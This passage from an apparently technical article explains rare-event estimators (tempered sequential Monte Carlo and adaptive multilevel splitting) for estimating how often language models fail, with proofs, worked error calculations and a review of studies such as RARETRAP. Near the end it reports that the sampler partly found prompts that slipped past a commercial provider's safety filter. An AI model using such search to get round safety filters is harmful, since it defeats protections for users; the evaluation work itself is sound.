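The other common series uses rising score thresholds. Level *t* is the reference distribution restricted to inputs that score at least ℓₜ, and the last threshold marks failure. *Multilevel splitting* is the older name for this approach. The version that picks its thresholds during the run is what engineers call subset simulation, and *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (2014) describes it as an adaptive SMC method. Catanach and Beck (2018), in *Bayesian Updating and Uncertainty Quantification using Sequential Tempered MCMC*, place tempering and subset simulation in one family with the same three operations.

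Only the weights and the acceptance rule change. A particle gets weight 1 if it reaches the new threshold and 0 if it does not, so the average weight is the share that survives. Resampling copies the survivors, and the move step rejects any change that takes a particle below the current threshold. Bect, Li and Vazquez (2016), in *Bayesian subset simulation*, write the estimate as the product of the surviving shares:

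$$p=\prod_{t=1}^{T}P\big(s(x)\ge\ell_t\mid s(x)\ge\ell_{t-1}\big)$$

Here ℓ₀ is low enough to include every input. With thresholds of 13, 15, 17, 18 and 19 ones in the toy problem, the expected shares are 13.2, 15.7, 6.2, 15.6 and 10.0 percent, and their product is again 21/2²⁰. The last threshold defines the failure, so the estimate needs no further correction.

Au and Beck's original subset simulation instead populates each level by starting one Markov chain from each survivor and running the chains until together they have produced a full population. Bect and colleagues regard the two schemes as essentially similar. If the thresholds are fixed in advance, both produce particles with exactly the right distribution.

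The precision of the two series is simplest to compare if we assume perfect moves, which turn every particle into a fresh independent draw from its level. Dai and colleagues show that each reweighting step then adds about (1/*e* − 1)/*N* to the relative variance of the estimate, where *e* is the effective sample size as a share of *N*. For thresholds, *e* is the share of particles that survive. The four tempered steps and the last correction together add about 9.5/*N*, and the five thresholds add about 41/*N*. With 1,000 particles, the relative error is about 10 percent for tempering and 20 percent for thresholds. Each method uses five populations, or 5,000 strings. Direct sampling would need about 5 million strings to reach a 10 percent error.

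The toy problem makes tempering look better than it is, because its score is a sum of independent parts and every one brings a string equally close to failure. Real moves are also far from perfect. *Optimised Annealed Sequential Monte Carlo Samplers* (2024) makes similar assumptions to analyse the variance but describes them as unlikely to hold in practice, although using many MCMC moves per level brings the sampler closer to meeting them.

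Another difference, which may matter more for language models, is that tempering depends on the scale of the scores. The threshold version uses only their ranking, so replacing a toxicity score with its logarithm changes nothing if the thresholds are transformed the same way. With tempering, if the score is response length in tokens, a step in β that suits answers of 500 tokens can put almost all the weight on a single answer of 15,000 tokens. Capping the score or taking its logarithm helps, if the tester notices the problem.

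A threshold, by contrast, blocks every move to a prompt that scores below it. Suppose two kinds of prompt make a model fail, and every path of small changes between them passes through harmless prompts. Once the threshold is above the scores of those harmless prompts, no particle can move between the two kinds. Under tempering, a particle can still move to a lower-scoring prompt, though large drops in score become rare as β grows.

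Thresholds also lose any failure that scores below the final threshold. In *Adaptive Multilevel Splitting*, which applies the method to pricing financial options, Gozzo (2025) therefore requires every rare outcome to reach the final threshold, though other outcomes may reach it too. Tempering doesn't need this condition because every input the reference distribution can produce keeps a positive probability at every level. If the score misjudges some failures, tempering still counts them correctly on average, although most runs may miss them.

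A similar problem arises when the score itself changes during a run, for instance when the tester retrains a lightweight classifier halfway through. Some inputs above the new threshold may have been below the old one, in which case the sampler would already have discarded them. Cérou and colleagues use a method that keeps improving an approximate score as it runs. They prefer exponential weights partly because these weights don't require each level to lie inside the previous one.

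### Why the estimate is unbiased

With levels fixed in advance, the estimate is unbiased for any number of particles, even with ten particles and moves that hardly change anything. The proof takes one step at a time and keeps track of a product. Let *Ẑ*ₜ be the product of the average weights up to level *t*. The claim is that for any function *f*,

$$\mathbb E\left[\hat Z_t\cdot\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N f\big(x_t^{(i)}\big)\right]=\sum_x \pi(x)\,e^{\beta_t s(x)}f(x)$$

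At level 0 the particles are draws from the reference distribution and *Ẑ*₀ = 1, so the claim is true. Suppose it is true at level *t* − 1, and take the population at that level as given. Write *K*ₜ*f*(*x*) for the expected value of *f* after a particle at *x* has made its level-*t* move. Resampling picks particle *j* with probability *w*ⱼ/Σ*w*, so the expected average of *f* in the new population is

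$$\sum_{j}\frac{w_j}{\sum_i w_i}\,K_tf(x_j)$$

The sampler also multiplies *Ẑ* by the average weight, Σ*w*/*N*. The random sum of weights then cancels, which leaves

$$\hat Z_{t-1}\cdot\frac1N\sum_j w_j\,K_tf(x_j)$$

This has the same form as the claim at level *t* − 1, with *w*(*x*)*K*ₜ*f*(*x*) in the place of *f*. Its average over all runs is therefore

$$\sum_x\pi(x)\,e^{\beta_{t-1}s(x)}\,w(x)\,K_tf(x)=\sum_x\pi(x)\,e^{\beta_t s(x)}\,K_tf(x)=\sum_x\pi(x)\,e^{\beta_t s(x)}f(x)$$

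The last equality holds because the move leaves the level's distribution unchanged, so the average of *f* is the same before and after the move. This proves the claim at level *t*, and therefore at every level. Setting *f* = 1 shows that *Ẑ* is an unbiased estimate of the normalising constant. Setting *f*(*x*) = *F*(*x*)*e*^(−β*s*(*x*)) at the last level shows that the corrected estimate averages to the failure rate. The same proof covers thresholds, where the weights are 0 or 1, as long as a run that loses all its particles returns zero.

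The proof holds for any *N*, however slowly the moves mix. Even a move that leaves every particle in place satisfies the condition, because it leaves every distribution unchanged.

The condition rules out some natural shortcuts. Suppose a language model rewords each prompt, and the sampler accepts or rejects the new version by its score alone. The correct rule also uses the probabilities of the original and reworded prompts under the reference distribution, and the probability of proposing the change in each direction. Leaving these out generally changes the distribution that the particles follow, which can bias the estimate by any amount. Two other conditions are that the starting particles come from the reference distribution and that the score is exact. Scores estimated from a few responses need separate treatment.

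Dai and colleagues note that resampling only when the effective sample size is low keeps the estimate unbiased if the levels are fixed. *Unbiased simulation of rare events in continuous time* (2021) cites a 2011 proof by Amrein and Künsch that splitting with fixed thresholds is also unbiased, but adds that existing implementations for continuous-time processes generally lose this property.

### Why a single run usually comes out too low

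If the moves in the toy problem do nothing, the estimate is as erratic as one from direct sampling. With 1,000 particles, about 98 percent of runs start without a failing string and return zero, because the sampler can only copy the strings it started with. The other 2 percent return about 50 times the true rate on average.

Moves that mix slowly cause a milder form of the same error. The population misses some of the inputs that contribute most to the next average, so the estimate is too low. Occasionally a run finds these inputs and makes many copies of them, and its estimate is far too high.

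Large underestimates can be much more likely than large overestimates. If an estimate is never negative and averages to the true failure rate *p*, it can exceed 10*p* in at most one run in ten, and 100*p* in at most one in 100, because otherwise its average would be more than *p*. Underestimates have no such limit, and nearly every run can return a tenth of *p* or less. A high estimate from a correctly built sampler is therefore some evidence that the failure rate is high, while a low estimate may only mean that the sampler didn't find the failures.

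Bréhier, Gazeau and colleagues (2015), in *Unbiasedness of some generalized Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms*, measured how skewed the estimates can be. They simulated random motion between two valleys connected by two channels, and estimated the probability of reaching the second valley before returning to the first. They did 6 million runs, each with 100 simulated paths. When the score was the horizontal position, the average estimate at the lowest temperature was 6.5 × 10⁻¹¹. Removing the 1,000 highest estimates lowered the average to 1.0 × 10⁻¹¹. Nearly all the successful runs had used only the lower channel, but the few that used only the upper channel gave estimates thousands of times larger.

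With distance from the starting valley as the score, removing the 1,000 highest estimates lowered the average much less, from 6.2 to 4.8 × 10⁻¹¹. Both scores give unbiased estimates, and the two full averages agree well. But with fewer runs, the confidence intervals from different scores did not overlap, and an observer could easily have concluded that the algorithm was biased. Bréhier and colleagues call this "apparent bias". It occurs because when a set of runs misses the rare large estimates, the variance calculated from that set is also too low. At a still lower temperature, even 6 million runs were not enough to make the intervals for all three scores they tried overlap.

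Taking logarithms introduces a real bias. Programs usually store ln *Ẑ*, because products of many weights can become too large or too small for ordinary computer numbers, and people naturally compare rare rates on a logarithmic scale. But the average of a logarithm is never more than the logarithm of the average:

$$\mathbb E[\ln\hat p]\le\ln\mathbb E[\hat p]=\ln p$$

For small errors, the log estimate is too low on average by about half the relative variance. With a relative error of 10 percent, that is 0.005, which hardly matters, but the bias matters a lot when errors are large. Bréhier and colleagues describe an idealised case of splitting in which the estimate, divided by the true rate, approaches a log-normal distribution with median *e*^(−σ²/2), where σ² = −ln(*p*)/*N*. At a failure rate of one in 50,000, the median estimate is about 58 percent of the true rate with ten particles and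 99.5 percent with 1,000. That case assumes perfect resampling, so poor mixing can make the shortfall much larger. A tester who combines several runs should average the estimates rather than their logarithms, because averaging the logarithms brings back the downward bias, and a single run that returns zero makes the average log meaningless.

### Levels chosen during the run

Nobody knows the right levels in advance, so most programs choose them from the particles. A tempered sampler can choose the next β so that the effective sample size falls to a target, such as half of *N*. A threshold sampler can set each threshold so that the best tenth of the population survives. With either rule, the proof of unbiasedness no longer applies, because the weight function depends on the same particles it weights.

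If the starting population happens to contain several strings with many ones, the average weight at any given β is too high. These strings also make the weights more uneven, so the sampler chooses a smaller step, which limits the overestimate. If the population happens to lack such strings, the average weight is too low and the sampler takes a larger step, which increases the underestimate, so the errors no longer cancel. For the first step of the toy problem, with a target of 25 percent, a first-order calculation gives a relative bias of about −7/*N*. With 1,000 particles, that is −0.7 percent, while the random error of the same step is 5.5 percent.

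This bias is too small to worry about in a single run. But averaging over 100 independent runs cuts the random error to a tenth, about 0.55 percent for that step, without reducing the bias. Dai and colleagues note that using the particles to tune the moves, such as by choosing their step size, may also bias the estimate, although the error vanishes as *N* grows.

Some forms of splitting choose their thresholds as they go and remain exactly unbiased. The simplest removes only the lowest-scoring particle at each iteration, replaces it with an independent draw from the inputs that score higher, and multiplies the estimate by 1 − 1/*N*. Assume a continuous score, and measure progress by −ln *P*(score > ℓ), which runs from 0 to −ln *p* as the threshold ℓ rises to the failure threshold. On this scale the distance from one threshold to the next is exponentially distributed with mean 1/*N*. The number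 of iterations *Q* before the threshold reaches failure is then a Poisson variable with mean −*N* ln *p*, and

$$\mathbb E\left[\left(1-\tfrac1N\right)^{Q}\right]=e^{(-N\ln p)\cdot(-1/N)}=e^{\ln p}=p$$

*Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting algorithms in an idealized case* (Bréhier, Lelièvre and Rousset, 2014) proves the same result for a sampler that removes any fixed number of particles at a time. The case is idealized because it assumes independent draws, which are usually as hard to get as the failure rate itself.

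The 2015 proof by Bréhier and colleagues does not need that assumption when the particles are random processes that unfold over time. The sampler copies a better-scoring path up to the moment it first passes the threshold, then simulates the rest afresh. Because the new ending is an exact random continuation, the estimate is unbiased for any score and any number of particles. A language model's response to a fixed prompt fits this setting, since the sampler can copy a half-finished response and let the model continue it with new random tokens. A population of prompts changed by MCMC moves lacks this structure, and Bréhier and colleagues state that their result is for processes that unfold over time.

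Even there, ties must be handled carefully. In one of their tests, the true probability was 1.2 × 10⁻¹⁰. A faulty version that removed one path at a time, even when several shared the lowest score, returned 1.4 × 10⁻¹² on average, roughly 100 times too low. The correct version removes every path at or below the threshold, counts all of them in the estimate, and copies only paths strictly above it. Gozzo adds that the sampler must choose at random which paths to copy, because a fixed rule introduces bias. Another faulty version did choose at random but included paths tied at the threshold, and it returned about half the true probability.

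Ties are common with coarse scores. In the toy problem, a sampler that keeps the best 100 of 1,000 starting strings will almost always set its first threshold at 13 ones. About 132 strings reach that threshold, so if the sampler records a surviving share of 10 percent, this step alone makes the estimate 24 percent too low. With a judge that gives only five scores, those scores are the natural thresholds, and the tester can fix them before the run.

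*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* describes another option, which is to fix a long list of closely spaced thresholds in advance and resample only when a given proportion of the particles has fallen below the current one. The timing of resampling then depends on the particles, but the thresholds do not.

For prompts and other inputs that change through MCMC moves, Dai and colleagues recommend running the sampler twice. The tester uses the first run to choose the levels and tune the moves, then freezes these settings, starts a second run from new random draws, and reports only the second run's estimate. This roughly doubles the computation. If the levels are poorly chosen, the estimate will be less reliable but still unbiased.

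## Choosing the levels, the number of particles and the moves

A tester has to decide how far apart to place the levels, how many particles to use, and how the move step changes a prompt. These choices depend on each other. For example, widely spaced levels need fewer rounds but better moves.

### What each level adds to the error

Suppose the levels are thresholds, *p*ⱼ is the share of particles at level *j* − 1 that reach threshold *j*, and the moves are so good that each population consists of *N* fresh independent draws. The estimate is then a product of independent direct-sampling estimates, as *Large deviations principle for the Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Algorithm* (2015) describes it. Each estimated share has mean *p*ⱼ and variance *p*ⱼ(1 − *p*ⱼ)/*N*, so the average of its square is *p*ⱼ² times 1 + (1 − *p*ⱼ)/(*p*ⱼ*N*). For independent factors these averages multiply, which gives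 the squared relative error of the whole estimate:

$$\frac{\mathbb E[\hat p^2]}{p^2}-1=\prod_j\left(1+\frac{1-p_j}{p_jN}\right)-1\approx\sum_j\frac{1-p_j}{p_jN}$$

With a failure rate of 0.00001, 1,000 particles and five levels that each keep a share of 0.1, each level adds 0.9/(0.1 × 1,000) = 0.009 to the squared relative error. The total is 0.045, so the relative error is about 21 percent. The first population takes 1,000 model runs. Each of the other four starts with 100 survivors whose scores are known and needs 900 new prompts, so the total is 4,600 runs. Direct sampling would need 1/(0.045 × 0.00001), or about 2.2 million runs, for the same relative error.

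*Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* points out that, for a given number of levels, the sum is smallest when all the shares are equal. A very small share at even one level can make the estimate unreliable. If four levels each keep half the particles and the last keeps only 16 in 100,000, the product is still 0.00001, but the relative error is about 250 percent.

A program that chooses its thresholds during the run gets roughly equal shares automatically, and *Fluctuation Analysis* proves that for large populations this is as precise as using the best fixed thresholds. The next table shows how much computation different fractions require at a failure rate of 0.00001, still assuming perfect moves.

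| Share kept | Number of factors | Relative error with 1,000 particles | Model runs with 1,000 particles | Model runs for a 21% error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 3 | 45% | 2,980 | 13,700 |
| 10% | 5 | 21% | 4,600 | 4,600 |
| 50% | 17 | 13% | 9,000 | 3,300 |
| 90% | 110 | 11% | 11,900 | 3,200 |

Keeping only 1 percent is wasteful, and keeping more than half gains almost nothing. *Central Limit Theorem for Adaptive Multilevel Splitting Estimators in an Idealized Setting* (Bréhier, Goudenège and Tudela, 2015) shows that when the sampler replaces only a few particles at a time, the squared relative error approaches −ln(*p*)/*N*, which in this example gives a relative error of 10.7 percent with 1,000 particles. Keeping a larger share also takes longer because it needs more rounds, which must run one after another. Keeping 90 percent reaches a 21 percent error with about 270 particles, but it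 needs 109 rounds of 27 new prompts each, too few per round to make good use of hardware that can run hundreds at once.

The same formula holds for a tempered run if the target effective sample size, as a share of the population, replaces *p*ⱼ. The program can find each β by bisection, using only scores it already has. Catanach and Beck set the target through the coefficient of variation of the weights, which is their standard deviation divided by their mean. A coefficient of 1 corresponds to an effective sample size of half the population. Unlike with thresholds, the failure rate alone doesn't determine the number of steps.

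### How many particles

Under the same assumptions, the error the tester will accept determines the number of particles. Five shares of 0.1 contribute 45/*N* to the squared relative error, so a relative error of 10 percent requires 4,500 particles and 20,700 model runs.

Very small populations also make an estimate of zero more likely. With fixed thresholds, a run stops and returns zero if no particle reaches the next threshold, as *Fluctuations of Rare Event Simulation with Monte Carlo Splitting* (2022) notes. The chance of this at one level is (1 − *p*ⱼ)^*N*. When *p*ⱼ is 0.1, the chance is 12 percent with 20 particles and negligible with 100. But if one threshold is so high that only one particle in 1,000 reaches it on average, 37 percent of runs with 1,000 particles end there.

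### How correlation reduces the gain

Real moves leave a particle similar to what it was before, and copies of one survivor similar to each other. Catanach and Beck give an approximation for the resulting loss, in which every survivor is copied and every copy then makes its own moves. Write *n*ₖ for the effective number of independent particles at level *k*, and ρ for the correlation between a particle's state before and after the move step. For a large population and a kept share *p*₀, their formula becomes

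$$\frac{1}{n_{k+1}}\approx\frac1N+\frac{\rho^2}{p_0}\cdot\frac{1}{n_k}$$

The effective number settles at *N*(1 − ρ²/*p*₀) if ρ² is smaller than *p*₀, but keeps shrinking towards zero as the run adds levels if ρ² is larger. To prevent that shrinkage, a sampler that keeps a tenth of its particles needs ρ below 0.32, and one that keeps half needs ρ below 0.71.

In the example with five shares of 0.1, suppose each copy makes one move and ρ is 0.5. The effective number falls from 1,000 to 286, 103, 40 and 16. The error formula then gives a relative error of about 97 percent. Direct sampling would need about 107,000 tests to match that. The sampler uses 5,000 model runs, so it is about 21 times as efficient as direct sampling, compared with 480 times under perfect moves.

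The tester can respond by keeping more particles or by making more moves. Keeping half, with one move per copy, takes 17,000 runs and gives an error of about 18 percent. Keeping a tenth but making four moves per copy also takes 17,000 runs and gives an error of about 22 percent, assuming each move halves the correlation. Spending the 17,000 runs on a larger population with the original settings would still leave an error of about 52 percent.

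Small edits to a prompt can leave a much higher correlation. If the correlation is 0.9 after one move, it takes about 20 moves to reduce it to 0.12. The method then needs 81,000 model runs for a 23 percent error. This is about 24 times as efficient as direct sampling, so the method is clearly worthwhile at this failure rate, but it would not be at one in 1,000.

### Moves for text

All the moves below use the Metropolis–Hastings rule. It helps to collect everything in the rule except the severity scores into one factor:

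$$R=\frac{\pi(x')\,g(x\mid x')}{\pi(x)\,g(x'\mid x)}$$

A tempered sampler accepts the new prompt *x*′ with probability min(1, *R* *e*^(β(*s*(*x*′) − *s*(*x*)))). A threshold sampler rejects *x*′ if it scores below the threshold, and otherwise accepts it with probability min(1, *R*). The threshold sampler can apply the min(1, *R*) test first and run the tested model only on prompts that pass. When *R* is usually small, this avoids most model runs.

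The simplest move changes one template slot. If the sampler picks a slot at random and draws its new value from that slot's reference distribution, independently of the other slots, then *R* = 1 and acceptance depends only on severity. The tester needs only the model's responses. This move works poorly when a failure depends on several slots at once. Suppose a model fails whenever a fraction equals 2/7, and the template has separate slots for the numerator and the denominator. A particle at 2/7 may be unable to reach 4/14 by changing one slot at a time, because the model doesn't fail on 4/7 or 2/14, and both may score badly. The sampler then needs a move that changes both slots together.

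Replacing a single token works the same way if the reference distribution draws tokens independently and the sampler draws the replacement from that distribution. If the reference distribution is a language model that writes prompts, the sampler must compute the probability of the whole new prompt, because changing one token affects the probabilities of all later tokens. A random replacement usually produces nonsense. If the new prompt is 10,000 times less probable than the old one and the proposal is symmetric, *R* is 0.0001. Drawing replacements from a model that predicts a missing token from its context produces more plausible text, but *R* must include that model's probabilities for both the old token and the new one.

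None of these edits works for a log of user conversations, because an edited conversation is usually not in the log and so has probability zero. A move can only jump to another logged conversation, for instance one of the 50 most similar. Conversation B can be on A's list of similar conversations when A is not on B's. The reverse move is then impossible, so *R* is 0 and the sampler must reject the jump.

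### Regenerating a span

A language model can also rewrite several words at once, which changes more of the prompt and keeps it fluent. Suppose the reference distribution is the distribution of prompts that a certain model writes. The move deletes the middle of a prompt and lets the same model write a new middle of the same length, seeing only the beginning. The natural logarithms of the probabilities might be:

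| Part of the prompt | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Middle, given the beginning | −20 | −17 |
| End, given everything before it | −12 | −14 |

The beginning is the same in both prompts, so the ratio of their reference probabilities is *e*^((−17 − 14) − (−20 − 12)) = *e*. The sampler proposes the new middle with probability *e*^−17 and would propose the old one with probability *e*^−20, so the proposal ratio is *e*^−3. Multiplying the two ratios gives *R* = *e*^−2, or about 0.14. The probabilities of the two middles cancel, so *R* depends only on the probability of the unchanged end after each middle.

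If β is 1.5 and severity rises from 2.0 to 3.0, a tempered sampler accepts with probability *e*^(−2 + 1.5), or about 0.61. A threshold sampler accepts with probability 0.14 if the new prompt reaches the threshold. A program that left out *R* would always accept in both cases. Over many moves, it would fill the population with prompts that the reference distribution rarely produces because their endings don't fit.

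This move requires probabilities from the model that writes prompts, but only responses from the model under test. The tester can't use a commercial rewording service that returns text without probabilities, because they are needed to compute *R*. The move also fails when the unchanged end is long, since a new middle often makes that end much less probable.

Rewriting everything from a random cut point onwards avoids that problem, because no original text remains after the rewritten part. *R* is then 1 for prompts of fixed length, and otherwise the old length divided by the new one, because a uniformly random cut is more likely to fall at any given position in a shorter prompt. But cuts near the start usually discard whatever made the prompt severe. If nearly all the accepted moves have late cuts, the openings rarely change and the copies of a survivor stay alike.

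*Sampling for Quality* (Markovic-Voronov, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses span regeneration inside SMC to get better answers from a model. It rewrites the last part of a response, but only for duplicated particles with low rewards, and it uses one target distribution for the weights and another for the moves. These shortcuts are sensible when the goal is a good answer, but they would bias an estimate of a failure rate. If only low-scoring particles can move, some will move to high scores while no high-scoring particle can move back, so the moves no longer leave the level's distribution unchanged.

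### Gradients and continuous spaces

A sampler with access to a model's internals can compute how the severity score would change with each token and propose the most promising replacements. Each proposal needs a backward pass through the model. The acceptance rule must also account for how rarely the sampler proposes the reverse change. Suppose the sampler proposes a risky word with probability 0.2 and would propose the original word back with probability 0.001. If both prompts are equally likely under the reference distribution, *R* is 0.005. A large enough rise in severity can make up for this in a tempered run, but not in a threshold run, where all prompts above the threshold count equally and the sampler accepts only one such proposal in 200.

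This is one reason to take the gradient of the reference distribution instead of the score. Parulekar and Liu do this in their threshold sampler, GA-AMLS, which moves through a model's activations. For a point *u*, the proposal is

$$u'=u+h\,\nabla\log\pi(u)+\sqrt{2h}\,\xi$$

where *h* sets the step size and ξ is random Gaussian noise. The gradient term pulls the proposal towards typical activations, so fewer proposals fail because they are improbable. The sampler needs access to the activations, and an activation it finds may not correspond to any real text.

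A sampler can also move in a continuous space and convert each point into a prompt. In RARETRAP, the sampler of Eshra and colleagues, each prompt comes from 200 independent standard normal numbers. The sampler shifts each number slightly, from *z* to *z*′, and accepts the shift with probability min(1, *e*^(−(*z*′² − *z*²)/2)). For example, it accepts a shift from 1.0 to 1.5 with probability 54 percent. The sampler then converts all 200 numbers into a prompt, runs the model once, and keeps the new prompt if it reaches the threshold. Testing the numbers one at a time avoids the very low acceptance rate of a single test on all 200.

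This approach needs only the tested model's responses, and the tester doesn't have to compute the probability of any prompt. But the conversion picks the nearest token at each position, so a very small step can return the same prompt. A larger step can replace many tokens at once, because all the positions depend on the same 200 numbers. The sampler can make gradual progress only if some step size changes the prompt slightly.

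### Setting the size of a move

Samplers usually set the step size from the acceptance rate. For random steps in a continuous space, Catanach and Beck aim for 23.4 percent and multiply the step width after each level by *e*^(2.1(*a* − 0.234)), where *a* is the acceptance rate just measured. If the sampler accepts 5 percent of its proposals, the next level's steps are about a third smaller. Eshra and colleagues aim for 30 percent, and Parulekar and Liu aim for 57 percent with gradient-guided moves. When the moves edit text, the step size is the number of slots, tokens or sentences that change. The 23.4 and 57 percent targets are only a rough guide there, because they come from theory about high-dimensional continuous spaces.

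A high acceptance rate can also be misleading. If changing a person's name in a maths problem has no effect on severity, the sampler will accept almost every such change without exploring anything that matters. Parulekar and Liu make the same point about their sampler, and also measure how quickly a moving particle's scores become unrelated to its earlier ones. A simple version for prompts is to compute the correlation between scores before and after the whole move step, and to add moves until that correlation is low enough for the kept share.

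### What goes wrong and what to change

#### One ancestor takes over

If the program labels every starting prompt and each copy keeps the label of its original, the tester can count how many distinct labels remain at each level. The count falls even if the moves are perfect. With 1,000 particles, if a tenth are kept at each level and each survivor is copied ten times, about 100 labels are left after the first threshold, then 65, 49, 40 and 33. Only two or three labels after five levels would be a warning, especially if the prompts still share long passages with the starting prompts they came from.

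Common ancestry does little harm if the moves have made the descendants independent, so the first remedy is to make more moves per copy. Keeping a larger share of the particles at each level and using a larger population also help. The resampling scheme matters too. If the program draws 1,000 copies from 100 survivors at random, the number of copies per survivor typically differs from the average of ten by about three. Systematic resampling, which uses evenly spaced points instead of separate random draws, gives each survivor exactly ten copies and leaves the estimate unbiased.

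#### A type of failure disappears early

If small changes can't turn one type of failure into another, the sampler can't recover a type whose early versions fell below the first threshold. A single run can still look normal, since the scores rise, the moves succeed and the ancestors may be varied. The loss shows up when independent runs end with different kinds of failures or give estimates that fall into separate groups.

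Catanach and Beck ran into this kind of problem in a simulated water network where heavy demand at any of three junctions could cause a failure. Their estimates of the failure probability were around 3 in 10 million but agreed only to within a factor of ten, and they suspect that having three separate failure types contributed to the spread. They found it impractical to wait for particles to cross between types, so they rely on resampling to keep the types in proportion and tune the moves so that each particle explores its own type well.

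Resampling can only do this while every type is still in the population. If one starting prompt in 1,000 can lead to a certain type, 37 percent of runs with 1,000 particles start without it. A larger population helps, and so does keeping a larger share of the particles at the first few levels, where the score is least informative. If the tester knows what separates the types, such as the topic slot of a template, it is safer to run one sampler per topic, multiply each result by the topic's probability under the reference distribution, and add them up.

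#### Almost no moves succeed

If the sampler accepts 1 percent of its proposals and makes ten moves per particle, 90 percent of the copies never change. The output then contains many identical prompts, and the best score stops rising because the population has few new prompts. At an acceptance rate of 30 percent, only 3 percent of the copies would be unchanged.

The program should record why it rejects each proposal, because the remedies differ. If most fail because *R* is small, the new text is too improbable, and a better proposal model or a shorter unchanged end may fix it. If most score below the threshold, the changes are too large or the score is too rough. The tester can try smaller edits, or mix frequent small edits with occasional large ones. If even the smallest edits nearly always score below the threshold, the problem is the score, and working around it with more moves will take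 a lot of computation.

#### Tied scores distort the kept share

Ties made the estimate 24 percent too low in one step of the toy problem, and a judge's coarse ratings can cause a much larger error. Suppose 700 of 1,000 prompts score 0, another 250 score 0.25, and 50 score higher. A program that keeps the best tenth sets its threshold at 0.25, which 300 prompts reach. If it records a share of 0.1 instead of 0.3, its estimate is a third of the correct value.

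In the worst case, the threshold doesn't move because every particle has reached it but fewer than a tenth score higher. The program then keeps every particle but records a share of 0.1 when the true share is 1, which makes the estimate ten times too low each time. A repeated value in the list of thresholds shows that this has happened. In one of Eshra and colleagues' sensitivity tests, with response length as the score, the list began 275, 275, 312, and they gave no estimate for that run.

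The simplest correction is to record the share of particles that actually reaches each threshold, and to stop the run if the threshold repeats. *Fluctuation Analysis* breaks ties by giving each particle a random number and using it to rank particles with equal scores. For the shares to stay correct at later levels, the program has to treat that number as part of the particle. Each move then proposes a new random number along with the new prompt, and the sampler compares the prompt's score and the number with the threshold.

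Breaking ties corrects the count but gives the sampler no information about which of the tied prompts is closer to failing. If only one in 1,000 prompts with a score of 0.5 or more reaches 0.75, the sampler can cross that gap only by chance. Crossing it in a single level with 1,000 particles adds a relative error of about 100 percent from that level alone. Random tie-breaking divides the gap into smaller steps, but they don't guide the sampler toward failures any better. The tester needs a finer score there, such as the judge's probability for each rating instead of the rating itself.

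## Experiments that search over a language model's inputs

Researchers used these samplers on image classifiers and simulated vehicles before they tried them on language models. In 2019 Webb, Rainforth and colleagues used adaptive multilevel splitting to estimate how often random changes to an image make a classifier fail. Parulekar and Liu describe the particles in that work as images that moved by random steps. In 2020 Sinha and colleagues used a method that adapts a population of samples step by step, and applied it to simulated driving. Corso, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Approach to Rare Event Estimation*, considered whole simulated journeys too complex to adapt in this way. They trained a policy to choose disturbances that cause failures, and corrected for its choices with importance weights. In a driving simulator, the disturbances could be a pedestrian's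 movements and errors in the car's sensors, but they tested the method on a pendulum that a controller has to keep upright.

Three studies from 2026 work with numbers instead of text because words, unlike pixels and sensor errors, cannot change by tiny amounts. Eshra and colleagues move through random vectors that they convert into prompts, Parulekar and Liu move through a model's internal activations, and Wang and colleagues use the hidden states of a judge model.

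### RARETRAP: from random numbers to prompts

RARETRAP turns its vector *z* of 200 random numbers into a prompt of 40 tokens. The small language model that supplies the tokens, which Eshra and colleagues call the surrogate, represents each token by a vector, called an embedding. For position ℓ in the prompt, RARETRAP computes the point

$$e_\ell(z)=\mu+C^{1/2}QR_\ell z$$

and inserts the token whose embedding is nearest. Here μ and *C* are the mean and covariance of the embeddings, *Q* selects a random 200-dimensional slice of the embedding space, and *R*_ℓ is a random rotation for that position. The program draws *Q* and the rotations once and then keeps them fixed. Without the rotations, every position would get the same token. The formula uses only the surrogate's embeddings and ignores its predictions about which word follows which, so nothing makes the 40 tokens form a sentence.

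The study measures two failures that waste computation. One is an answer of at least 20,000 tokens, and the other is almost endless repetition. Eshra and colleagues score repetition as 1 minus the product of the shares of consecutive token pairs, triples and quadruples that are distinct. If half of each kind are distinct, the score is 1 − 0.5³ = 0.875. The threshold for failure is 0.99.

When the first 200 prompts contain too few failures for a direct estimate, the sampler expands the population to 1,000 prompts and keeps the best 100 at each threshold, so each further level takes 900 model runs. For Claude Sonnet 4.6 at high reasoning effort, the thresholds were 878, 1,719 and 8,118 tokens, and 33.5 percent of the last population reached 20,000 tokens. The estimated failure probability is 0.1³ × 0.335 = 0.000335, from 3,700 runs.

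With prompts from one surrogate, Qwen3-0.6B, the estimated rate of overlong answers among ten open-weight models ranged from 0.13 percent for Nemotron-3.5-Lightning to 100 percent for Phi-4-reasoning, which exceeded the token limit on all 200 prompts. GPT-5.4 exceeded the limit 1.3 percent of the time at the "xhigh" reasoning setting. In nearly all of those cases, its hidden reasoning used every available token, so the user would have received no text. The lowest estimate was 0.0233 percent, for Sonnet 4.6 at medium effort with a smaller limit of 6,000 tokens.

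The provider's safety filter blocked 73 percent of the random prompts sent to Sonnet, but only about 30 percent of those in the fourth population. The sampler was therefore partly finding prompts that got past the filter. Both commercial models chose their words partly at random, so their figures are average failure rates, as long as the program kept each prompt's recorded answer and didn't draw a new one.

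Response length was a very good severity score. For Nemotron-Nano-9B, the thresholds were only 637 and 1,267 tokens, yet 93 percent of the population above the second threshold reached 20,000 tokens. On these prompts, an answer that passes about a thousand tokens often never stops. Few other failures give such a clear early signal, so the results provide little evidence about how well the sampler would work on harmful answers.

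### What direct sampling would have found

Direct sampling could have measured many of these rates with the same number of model runs. The table covers the 40 results for open-weight models and the three for commercial ones. It treats each reported rate as the true rate, and the last column assumes perfect moves.

| Model runs | Results | Reported rates | Failures expected from direct sampling | Relative error of direct sampling | Relative error of splitting at best |
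|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 16 | 16–100% | 32–200 | 0–16% | not used |
| 1,900 | 14 | 1.3–9.0% | 25–172 | 7–20% | 10–13% |
| 2,800 | 9 | 0.13–0.93% | 4–26 | 20–52% | 13–16% |
| 3,700 | 4 | 0.02–0.09% | 0.9–3.2 | 55–108% | 17% |

In 38 of the 43 cases, direct sampling would have produced at least nine failures on average, with a relative error of at most about a third. Sixteen of these 38 results were direct estimates. In another six, the failure rate was between 5 and 10 percent, where 1,900 direct samples are more accurate than splitting, even with perfect moves. The first threshold alone adds an error of about 9 percent to the splitting estimate.

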